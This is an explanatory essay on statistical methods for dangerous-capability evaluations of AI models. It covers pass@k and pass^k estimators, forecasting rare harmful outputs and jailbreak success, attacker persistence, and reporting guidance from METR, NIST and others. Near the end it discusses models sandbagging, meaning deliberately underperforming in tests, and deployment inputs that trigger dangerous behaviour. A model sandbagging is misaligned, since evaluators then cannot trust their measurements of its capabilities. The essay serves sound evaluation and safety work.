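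Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without generating the sentence.

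The main method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the main method came within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse cases. Many of the probabilities were so small that a large relative error made no practical difference.

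A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any answer that contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The forecast depends on only ten prompts, so a different evaluation set can noticeably change the result. A small set may also contain none of the unusual prompts that matter most in a large one. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the evaluators. If an attacker instead uses each refusal to adjust the next prompt, the forecast will probably be too low. Jones and colleagues also tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, while a deployed model may receive billions of requests.

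The method is harder to apply to an agent's capabilities. An agent can complete an attack with many different sequences of commands, so the evaluator can't calculate p from the probability of one text and has to count successes. If every attempt fails, the evaluator has no highest values to extrapolate from.

### Predicting coverage from a few attempts per task

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied repeated attempts at a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator who has made n attempts per task can estimate coverage directly for up to n attempts, but has to extrapolate beyond that.

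A common approach is to plot coverage against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicted coverage above 100%. All points on the curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are related. The slope may also change along the curve.

Their own method estimates how difficulty varies between tasks. It assumes the tasks' single-attempt success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, then calculates average coverage from the fitted curve.

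If α = 1, the expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts simplifies to β/(β + k). If β = 99, the average success rate is 1%, and coverage is 50% after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000.

Coverage at a large k depends mostly on the hardest tasks, so the method also gives those tasks more of the attempts. Suppose a model solves each task in half of a benchmark on 30% of attempts and can never solve the other half. If a small number of attempts is divided evenly among the tasks, the evaluator can't tell whether the unsolved tasks are impossible or merely hard, and the forecast will tend to be too high. Extra attempts at the unsolved tasks help to distinguish these cases.

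Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 previously recorded attempts per problem in maths, programming and jailbreaking. They used at most 10,000 attempts in total, fewer than 100 per problem, to predict coverage at up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were the most accurate overall, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of other methods' error.

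The method assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate, so it doesn't cover agents that reflect on their failures or use error messages, or attackers who adapt their prompts. A beta distribution also gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so its predicted coverage always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if the model can't do some of the tasks at all. In the recorded data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed 87 of 140 programming problems in all 10,000 attempts, and nobody can tell from those failures which problems are impossible for the model.

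The estimate can depend heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of many tasks and the model solves 10% of them. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt, coverage after ten attempts will be about 65%. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, coverage will stay at 10%. Adding more tasks with one attempt each can't distinguish these cases.

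Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. The pooled counts from n attempts per task determine average coverage for up to n attempts, but usually not for more than n, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

In the same recorded data, 16 attempts per task left the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts per task, the range for the maths problems shrank to about 3%, so a moderate increase in attempts can make the estimate much more precise.

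An estimate of the unsolved share can be wrong by a large factor even when the error in coverage is small. On one set of school maths problems, Kazdan and colleagues' method underestimated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85, under one way of treating the recorded success rates. A single problem with a success rate of 0.13% caused this error, and the unsolved share was only about 0.2%.

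The uncertainty matters more when many tasks remain unsolved. Singh and Singh give a simple range that uses only the share of tasks with no success. If that share is 60% after 16 attempts, it must be between 36% (0.6²) and 60% after 32 attempts, so coverage is between 40% and 64%. For 1,000 attempts, the same calculation gives a range of 40% to almost 100%. The full pattern of successes can narrow this range, but not by much if the tasks are so hard that there are few successes.

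### What a record of failures can certify

Even a record with no successes can support an upper limit on risk. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what such a record from a milestone evaluation implies about an attacker who keeps trying.

Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Each model failed all ten attempts at each stage. The researchers reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed. An evaluator who used only complete attempts would need about 10,000 failures to get a similar bound.

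The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. If every failure in a four-stage attack sends them back to the start, they must pass all four stages in a row. If they keep their progress, they still need four successes, but they can fail in between.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. If the model passed each stage 8.8% of the time, it would fail all forty tests with a probability of 2.5%, so 8.8% is the highest pass rate, assumed equal across stages, that is consistent with forty failures at that confidence level. The chance of four successes in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. A run of four could start at 166 places in a sequence of 169 tries, and 166 times 0.006% is just under 1%.

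If the attacker keeps their progress, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten tries and just over 1% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support a 1% risk limit over 169 tries if a failure resets everything, but over only ten if it doesn't. A more exact computer calculation raises the 169 to 185. If progress is kept, the forty failures are also consistent with a risk of more than 99.9% over 169 tries.

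The limit of ten applies to someone who writes an exploit on their own machine, because they can save each working part. An intruder whom defenders remove after every mistake is closer to the other case, though they may keep a stolen password or a map of the network. For tasks that save progress only at certain points, the limit is between the two.

The difference grows with the number of tries. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million tries at a four-stage task, an evaluator would need to observe about 1,200 failures if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, and about 16 million if the attacker keeps its progress.

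These limits depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which the evaluation doesn't test. Under this assumption, the model's success rate at each stage in deployment is never higher than its rate from the evaluators' prepared starting point, whatever happened earlier. An agent that learns from its failures would violate this. The calculation also assumes there is no other route to the goal, although Højmark and colleagues found that models often succeed without following the milestones.

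The assumption can also fail if the stages succeed or fail together. Suppose a model finds the right approach in 5% of its attacks and then passes every stage, but passes none in the rest. Tests that start afresh at each of the four stages would measure a 5% success rate at each. Multiplying those rates gives 0.0006%, although the real chance that an attack succeeds is 5%. An evaluator could test for this by letting the model continue from its own successful work at one stage and checking whether it passes the next stage more often than it does from the prepared starting point.

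## How should success over several attempts be calculated?

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. If its true success rate is exactly 30%, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 2.7% chance of succeeding in all three. But the 30% is an estimate from only ten attempts, and calculating from an estimate in this way gives results that are wrong on average. A better method considers every possible set of three attempts from the ten. At least one attempt succeeds in 71% of these sets, and all three succeed in 0.8%.

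### Counting groups of attempts

Ten attempts contain 120 groups of three. Mythos Preview failed seven of them, and those failures form 35 groups with no success. The other 85 groups contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 85/120, or 71%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%.

In general, if c of n attempts succeeded, the estimates are

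pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

The first formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They drew 200 samples for each of 164 programming problems and estimated coverage for up to 100 attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) added the second formula in *τ-bench* for customer service agents, which have to get things right every time.

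Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they give the right answer on average if evaluators repeat the whole test many times. Any three of the ten attempts are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)³. Since this holds for every group of three, the expected share of groups with no success is also (1 − p)³. The same argument works for groups in which every attempt succeeds.

Inserting p = 0.3 is like drawing three of the ten results and putting each back before drawing the next. The chance of three failures is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If the results are not put back, the chance is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or 29%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that using an old result twice is not equivalent to making a new attempt.

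The insertion method is biased because the observed rate can differ from p and the formulas are curved, so the errors don't cancel. For example, a model with p = 30% will often succeed once or five times in ten attempts. Averaged over many sets of ten attempts, the method would give 61% for pass@3 instead of 66%, and 4.7% for pass^3 instead of 2.7%.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single test. If a model succeeds twice in ten attempts, its estimated pass^3 is zero, although a model with a true rate of 20% would succeed three times in a row 0.8% of the time. When k equals n, the estimate for a task can only be 0% or 100%. For example, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, uses three attempts per task and k = 3. In one category of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once and 31% all three times.

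The formulas don't work when k is greater than n, so evaluators have to extrapolate. The formulas also count every attempt the grader accepted as a success, so any correction for grader error has to come before the calculation.

### How wide is the interval?

The exact 95% interval for p after 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. If p were at the lower end, three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Since pass@k and pass^k both rise with p, calculating them at the two ends of this interval gives their intervals too.

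| Quantity | Unbiased estimate | Inserting p = 0.3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success rate | 30% | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| pass@3 | 71% | 66% | 19% to 96% |
| pass^3 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.03% to 28% |

For a single task, the small number of attempts causes much more error than the choice of formula. Milletarì and Kundu give exact expressions for the standard errors of both estimators. With ten attempts and a true p of 30%, the standard error of the pass@3 estimate is about 22 percentage points, while using the observed rate in place of p introduces a bias of about 4 points. Averaging over 100 such tasks would cut the standard error to about 2 points but leave the bias at about 4.

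Evaluators often calculate a standard error by treating the observed rate as the true one. This fails when every attempt has the same result. After ten failures in ten attempts, the standard error is zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed.

### Why the calculation has to go task by task

Inserting a mean success rate into the coverage formula gave badly wrong figures for DeepSWE-preview. To see why, suppose a model never solves one task and solves another in 20% of attempts. Over ten attempts, its coverage is 0% on the first and 89% on the second, for an average of 45%. But inserting its mean success rate of 10% into the formula gives 65%. That figure is too high because half of the attempts go to a task the model never solves.

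Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of samples. The average chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts would be 63% if calculated separately for each problem and then averaged, but 99% if calculated from the mean success rate of 36%.

Using the mean rate makes pass^k too low instead. In the two-task example, pass^2 is 0% for one task and 4% for the other, for an average of 2%, but the mean rate gives 1%. For GPT-4o on retail tasks, the mean rate of about 61% would give a pass^8 of 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%.

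Inserting an observed success rate can therefore bias estimated coverage in either direction. Random variation in the attempts at one task makes the estimate too low, and combining tasks of different difficulty makes it too high. Applying the unbiased formula to each task and then averaging the results avoids both errors.

### Uncertainty from attempts and from tasks

A benchmark score is uncertain because the model might have been lucky in its attempts, and because other tasks might have been easier or harder for it. More attempts at the same tasks reduce only the uncertainty due to luck.

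Suppose evaluators draw M tasks at random from a large population and make N attempts at each. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is

(variance of p between tasks)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(MN)

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding attempts shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

One simulation covered 20 tasks, with 20 attempts at each and success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for differences between tasks raised it to 7.3 points, which widened the 95% interval from roughly 43%–53% to 34%–63%.

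For tasks like these, the formula gives an expected standard error of 6.8 points, and unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would lower it only to 6.5. Spreading the 400 attempts over 40 tasks would lower it to 5.0, and making one attempt at each of 400 tasks would lower it to 2.5. However, one attempt per task is not enough to estimate coverage, and a realistic cyberattack task can take a lot of work to build.

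Whether the second kind of uncertainty matters depends on the question. If evaluators want to know how often a model solves these particular 20 tasks, only the attempts add uncertainty, and the standard error in the simulation was 2.0 points. A developer deciding on safeguards usually cares about attacks in general, so the larger figure is more appropriate. Even that figure may be too small, because evaluators don't draw their tasks at random from all the attacks someone might try, and running more attempts doesn't make the tasks more representative.

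Evaluators can estimate both kinds of uncertainty together by resampling whole tasks. They draw as many tasks as the benchmark contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and keep all the attempts at each one. They then calculate the score, and repeat the process many times to see how much the score varies. Resampling individual attempts instead would hide the differences between tasks.

### Bayesian and hierarchical estimates

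A Bayesian estimate combines the results with a prior, a distribution describing which success rates seemed plausible beforehand. One common choice, the Jeffreys prior, in effect adds half a success and half a failure to the count. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated rate becomes 3.5/11, or 32%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 61%.

This method still leaves some chance of success after ten failures. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated coverage over three further attempts is 12%. With a uniform prior, which adds one success and one failure, it is 21%. When a model has never succeeded, the estimate depends largely on the prior, so it is weak support for a claim about a rare capability.

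A hierarchical model makes the choice of prior less arbitrary. It estimates the distribution of success rates across all the tasks, then uses that distribution as the prior for each task. If the other tasks suggest an average rate of 10%, and the prior counts for as much as ten attempts, a task with 3 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimate of 20%, halfway between its own rate and the average. A task with no successes in 10 attempts gets 5%.

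Moving extreme results towards the average usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, because some extreme results are due to luck. But it could be a mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation if the unusual task is the one that matters. A model may have learned one attack technique well, and its poor results on unrelated tasks are not good evidence that its three successes were lucky.

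### How much do real results vary?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs by testing three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings each. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on the full set of 500 software issues. The difference between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points.

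They then calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. With the typical standard deviation, a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 10-point improvement can be detected with one run of each. Many dangerous-capability benchmarks are much smaller than the one they used. On 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about three times as large, and nine runs of each agent would detect only differences of about 6 points or more. These calculations leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because every run used the same tasks.

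The gain from retrying also varied. Devstral-2 in one scaffold solved 63.5% of the issues in a single attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% in all five. In the other scaffold, at temperature 0, five attempts raised its score by 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study. (The paper also describes the 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's gap was 37.4 points.)

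In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts, about 15 points more than Qwen, and its pass^20 was 47.5%, about 37 points higher.

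Their standard error for Claude Opus 5's single-attempt rate was 1.9 points. Treating its 10,140 attempts as independent would have given about 0.5.

The pass^20 figures probably overstate the share of tasks solved every time. With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model solved all 20 times. The formula in the paper's appendix instead raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.36 of a success instead of zero. The published figure for Qwen3.8-27B, 10.93%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 507, which is consistent with the use of this formula.

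Further training of Qwen3.8-27B on similar tasks raised its single-attempt rate to 60.8%. But Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant difference between the two versions' coverage at five attempts, and almost no difference at 20. Most of the gain seems to have come from tasks that the original model could already solve sometimes. If the same happened with cyberattacks, the training would help an intruder who gets one attempt much more than one who gets 20.

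### When attempts are not independent

One attempt can affect the next if they share an environment. An agent might find a password that an earlier attempt saved to a file, or fail because an earlier attempt crashed a server. To prevent this, Li and colleagues gave each attempt its own copy of the tools and database.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together without affecting one another. Suppose an agent needs a web service that works on half of all days. The agent succeeds in 60% of attempts on those days and never on the others, so its average rate is 30%. If all three attempts take place on the same day, at least one succeeds 47% of the time and all three succeed 11% of the time. Independent attempts at the same average rate would give 66% and 2.7%. When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, coverage is lower and pass^k is higher than if they were independent.

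As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, both estimators require only that the attempts be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. They don't have to be independent. The same-day attempts are exchangeable, so the formulas correctly estimate, on average, how often three attempts on one day would include a success. These estimates don't apply to an attacker who spreads attempts over a month. The usual intervals are also much too narrow, because ten attempts on one day provide about as much information on the average success rate as two independent ones.

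If an agent learns from its earlier failures, its attempts are not independent, and its fifth is more likely to succeed than its first. To estimate success within five attempts, the evaluator then has to run the whole five-attempt sequence many times, each from a fresh start, and calculate the fraction of sequences that include a success. A hundred attempts provide only 20 observations this way, but those observations measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

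Stopping at the first success causes another error. Suppose an evaluator makes up to ten attempts at each task, stops after a success, and divides the number of successes by the number of attempts for each task. If p is 30%, these rates will average about 51% across tasks, because early successes produce high rates. Making the same number of attempts at every task, whatever the results, avoids this error.

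### Choosing the best configuration

Evaluators often try different prompts, tools, temperatures and model versions, and report the highest score. This is a sensible way to elicit capabilities, but that score is partly due to luck, as is the top score when a scorer picks the best of many candidates.

Suppose twenty configurations all have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tests each of them once on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring configuration will appear to succeed about 42% of the time, even though its true rate is the same as the others'.

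The effect is smaller if the tasks differ in difficulty, because all the configurations are tested on the same easy and hard tasks. If the model always fails half the tasks and solves each of the others 60% of the time, the best of the twenty configurations will score about 39%.

Some configurations usually do have higher true success rates than others. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 30%. The best-scoring of twenty configurations will then score about 45% on average, but its true rate will be about 36%. Trying all twenty was worthwhile because it found one 6 points better than average, but the evaluator should not report the winning score as that configuration's success rate.

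The best temperature can also depend on k. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for single attempts may therefore underestimate coverage. But choosing the best temperature separately for each k can inflate the result, because it adds another selection.

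As with a winning candidate, the remedy is to rerun the chosen configuration and report only the new result. Rerunning it on the same tasks removes the bias from lucky attempts, but the prompt may still suit those tasks unusually well. Using held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice, avoids both problems, but the estimate is less precise because it uses fewer tasks. If an evaluator splits 50 tasks in half, the standard error of a single run on the held-out half is about 9 points.

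Inflated scores make comparisons between models misleading, even if they may seem harmless when they lead a developer to add safeguards. For example, a new model tested in twenty configurations can appear to beat an equally capable old model tested in one.

### Development sets, reruns and exclusions

Under METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation, evaluators also improve the agent on a development set of tasks, then measure it on a separate test set. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they should use the most capable one, or explain why they expect the versions they tested to do best.

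How a failure is treated depends on its cause. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with capability and an easy fix would work on nearly any task, as with a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between, because a change that helps on one task may cause problems on another. For instance, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

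On the development set, evaluators should address all spurious failures and try to reduce real ones. They can stop once they have addressed every major type of failure, or the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. On the test set, they should leave real failures in the record, but may still correct spurious ones by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure, or counting the attempt as a success.

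These options can give noticeably different scores. Suppose an agent solves 15 of 50 test tasks, and 5 of its 35 failures are spurious. Its score is 30% if those five count as failures and 40% if they count as successes. If it would solve those five at the same rate as the other 45, rerunning them would give a score of about 33% on average. Counting them as successes gives a cautious upper estimate of what the agent could do, but a poor estimate of its success rate.

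Reruns can also bias the measured success rate upward if evaluators look for problems only in failed attempts. If they rerun a fifth of the failures because of faults that didn't affect the outcome, a true success rate of 30% will be measured as about 34%. Applying the same criteria to successful attempts avoids this bias.

METR is more worried about changes that lower the score, because a developer may benefit from a low one. If the score is significantly lower after evaluators exclude or rerun attempts, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Its rules for discarding successes are therefore strict. Evaluators should alter and rerun a task only if the task's code or the agent's code has a clear bug, or if a new test with people shows that the task is much easier than before. To exclude a task because the model memorised the solution, they need specific evidence, such as long passages copied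 from a published answer, and not just an unusually high score.

If an agent scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, evaluators may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks, especially if it fails in different ways on the two sets. METR suggests also testing a less specialised version of the agent to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

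## What should an evaluation report say?

A correctly calculated success rate can still be the wrong one to publish for a particular decision. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, a developer worried about people who will try once should look at that rate, while one worried about people who will try fifty times should look at the 64% coverage. Evaluators can't tell from the test results which of these worries is right, so they have to identify the decision and describe the person it concerns before choosing a figure.

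### Matching the figure to the threat

The number of attempts that person can make depends mostly on money and time. At $168 per run, the median cost on AISI's harder network, $1,000 buys about six attempts and $10,000 about sixty. McFadyen and colleagues want results for both large and small budgets, because the large ones indicate what well-resourced attackers could do and the small ones how accessible a capability is to everyone else.

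The time the person needs to recognise a success also matters. A script can test a hundred candidate exploits on a local copy in a little over three hours, at two minutes each. Testing a hundred candidate laboratory protocols one after another, at two weeks of bench work each, would take almost four years.

Someone with a hundred protocols has to pick a few to test. If each protocol has a 2% chance of working, coverage (the chance that at least one of the hundred works) is 87%, but someone who tests three at random has only a 6% chance of finding a working one. If a selector raises the share of working protocols among those three to 10%, the chance is 27%. Evaluators should report the chance of success with the selector, because it includes the difficulty of choosing.

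McFadyen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to feedback. Telling the model whether it answered correctly is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

A failure can also end the attack. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting a defender, who then locks the attacker out for good. An attempt ends in success with probability p and in a lockout with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again with the same odds, so one who never gives up succeeds with probability

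p/(p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are caught has a 29% chance of succeeding when defenders catch 5% of failures, and a 9% chance when they catch 20%. Limiting the attacker to fifty attempts hardly changes either figure, although with no defender, fifty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. If defenders catch every failure, the attacker's chance is 2%, the same as for a single attempt.

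Coverage measured over fresh attempts understates the danger from attackers who keep their progress between attempts. Evaluators who haven't measured sequences in which later attempts build on earlier ones should at least state that every attempt started from scratch.

| Threat | What decides the choice | Figure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit on one's own machine | Cheap attempts, visible success, no alarm | Coverage at the number of attempts the attacker can afford |
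| Breaking into a closely monitored network | An early failure may end the attack | Single-attempt success rate |
| Choosing a laboratory protocol | Slow tests, so the person can try only a few candidates | Success rate of the selected candidates |
| An operation that must work at several sites at once | One failure spoils it | pass^k, where k is the number of sites |

The factor in the last row can greatly reduce the risk. If each of five sites has an independent 60% chance of success, all five succeed only 8% of the time.

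A real attack may belong in two rows. An intruder could write an exploit at home, with a 64% chance of producing a working one in fifty attempts, and then use it on a monitored network where the rest of the attack succeeds 30% of the time. The complete attack succeeds about 19% of the time, so neither 64% nor 30% would be a fair headline figure.

### The dispute over headline figures

One view is that the headline result should be the highest that any plausible attacker could reach. A developer who underestimates a model may release it without safeguards, and one capable attacker is enough to do harm. An average over attempts can understate what that attacker would achieve.

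The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 *Best Practice* guidance recommends mean accuracy for describing typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The Network also accepts that evaluators may need different prompts for different models, because a model's results with a poorly suited prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

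The opposing view is that a best-of-many result overstates practical risk and makes models harder to compare. It does overstate the risk when an attacker can't make that many attempts, can't tell which one worked, or gets caught. A best result is also nearly meaningless without the number of attempts, because with enough of them a model will almost certainly succeed at least once on any task it can do at all. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 5,000.

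The second complaint also has some merit. Coverage could have hidden much of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview on Cybench, and it can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B solves every task in 20% of attempts. With three attempts per task, A's coverage is slightly higher, at 50% to 49%, but with four, B leads by 59% to 50%.

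Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don’t Pass@𝑘* that pass@k often produces unstable and misleading rankings when evaluators can run only a few attempts. They propose replacing it with a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success rate and an interval around it. This estimate suits comparisons between models, but a developer who needs to know what fifty attempts would achieve still has to calculate coverage and carry the uncertainty in the estimate through to that figure.

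Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls accuracy necessary but insufficient and says evaluators should also make reliability an objective. Two models with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how much an attacker gains by retrying.

Evaluators can resolve much of the dispute by specifying which kind of attacker the figure applies to. For decisions about safeguards, if attackers can retry freely and see what worked, the better headline is coverage at a stated number of attempts, reported alongside the single-attempt rate. For comparisons between models, the single-attempt rate at equal budgets is usually better. People will still disagree about which attackers are plausible, and evidence on that must come from outside the evaluation.

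### Attackers and ordinary inputs

A best-of-many result can also blur two claims about risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes human-bounding from generalization-bounding elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get out of a model, for example by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold, while generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for how dangerous the model might become when inputs it receives in deployment trigger dangerous behaviour.

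To put an upper limit on what human attackers could do, evaluators use a red team (testers who play the attackers) and argue that it is at least as capable as real attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists they represent.

The comparison should cover persistence as well, since a less skilled attacker who copies the team's method can outdo it by making more attempts.

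Redwood's argument also assumes that the model and the methods used with it stay fixed. When scaffolds or training methods improve, the developer has to run the evaluation again. Retesting works only while the model stays secure on the developer's own servers, because someone who has downloaded it can keep improving it outside the developer's control. A report therefore needs to state the test date and the versions of the model and scaffold.

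Repeated attempts put a much weaker bound on what deployment inputs might unlock, which depends on the number and variety of inputs the deployed model will receive. If one input in a million unlocks the behaviour, there is a 99.9% chance that a thousand similar test inputs will all miss it, but ten million deployment inputs will trigger it about ten times.

Extra attempts also reveal little more about what a model can do if it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test), because it will probably do so on the hundredth attempt as well as the first. To rule out sandbagging, Redwood suggests fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task, or arguing from other evidence that it is unlikely. A coverage figure for fifty attempts can support a claim about attackers who try fifty times, but it is very weak evidence about a model that behaves differently in deployment.

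### What current guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft guide called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network was still linking to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

NIST's draft best practices are voluntary and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that they include recording reasoning effort, watching for cheating, and giving confidence intervals or standard errors. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. NIST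 wants evaluators to state which they are estimating and how uncertain the estimate is.

NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. They don't measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a separate draft on uplift for comment until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" stands for super intelligence). In an uplift study, the participants usually decide how often to ask the model and which answer to trust, so these choices are part of what evaluators measure.

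The Network's guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the Network's first, advises evaluators to run each test item several times and record how many. They should also state how they combined the results for each item, because pass@k, a majority vote and a mean measure different things. The guidance's glossary describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments before collecting data, as best practice. Preregistering k would stop evaluators from choosing it after seeing which value looks best.

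The Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final one. It suggests splitting a benchmark into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result.

That split is awkward for dangerous-capability tests, which often have few tasks. In a suite of 50, it would leave only 10 to 15 for the final measurement, making the estimate even less precise than an even split would. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more. Keeping more tasks for the final measurement would make sense for a small suite.

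The Network also asks evaluators to check a language-model judge against human judgements on a representative sample. When successes are rare, that sample may contain too few accepted attempts to test the judge well. If the judge accepts 1% of attempts, for example, a sample of 200 will contain about two accepted ones. Evaluators should check accepted attempts separately because they determine coverage.

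The guidance sets no minimum number of attempts and no token budget. It does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, although the Network says many of the practices also apply to agents. For most cyber evaluations, then, the document helps with record-keeping but leaves the choice of figure to the evaluator.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets broader standards. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the test was meant to measure, so a grader that accepts broken exploits would undermine it. External validity means the result carries over to real conditions, which is doubtful if the model got feedback from an answer key that no attacker has. Other evaluators can't reproduce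 a coverage figure unless they know the number of attempts, the budget and the selection rule. These requirements don't determine how many attempts to run.

McFadyen and colleagues advise reporting scores across a range of budgets, which means publishing a curve of success against compute. They also want models compared over the same wide range. Readers can then see that a score still rising at the largest budget is a lower limit.

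Evaluators can draw such a curve from one set of long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues noted how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its final score. For a pass-or-fail task, the share of attempts that had succeeded by 1 million tokens is the estimated success rate at a budget of 1 million. (An agent that knew its budget was small might work differently, so the low end of the curve is approximate.)

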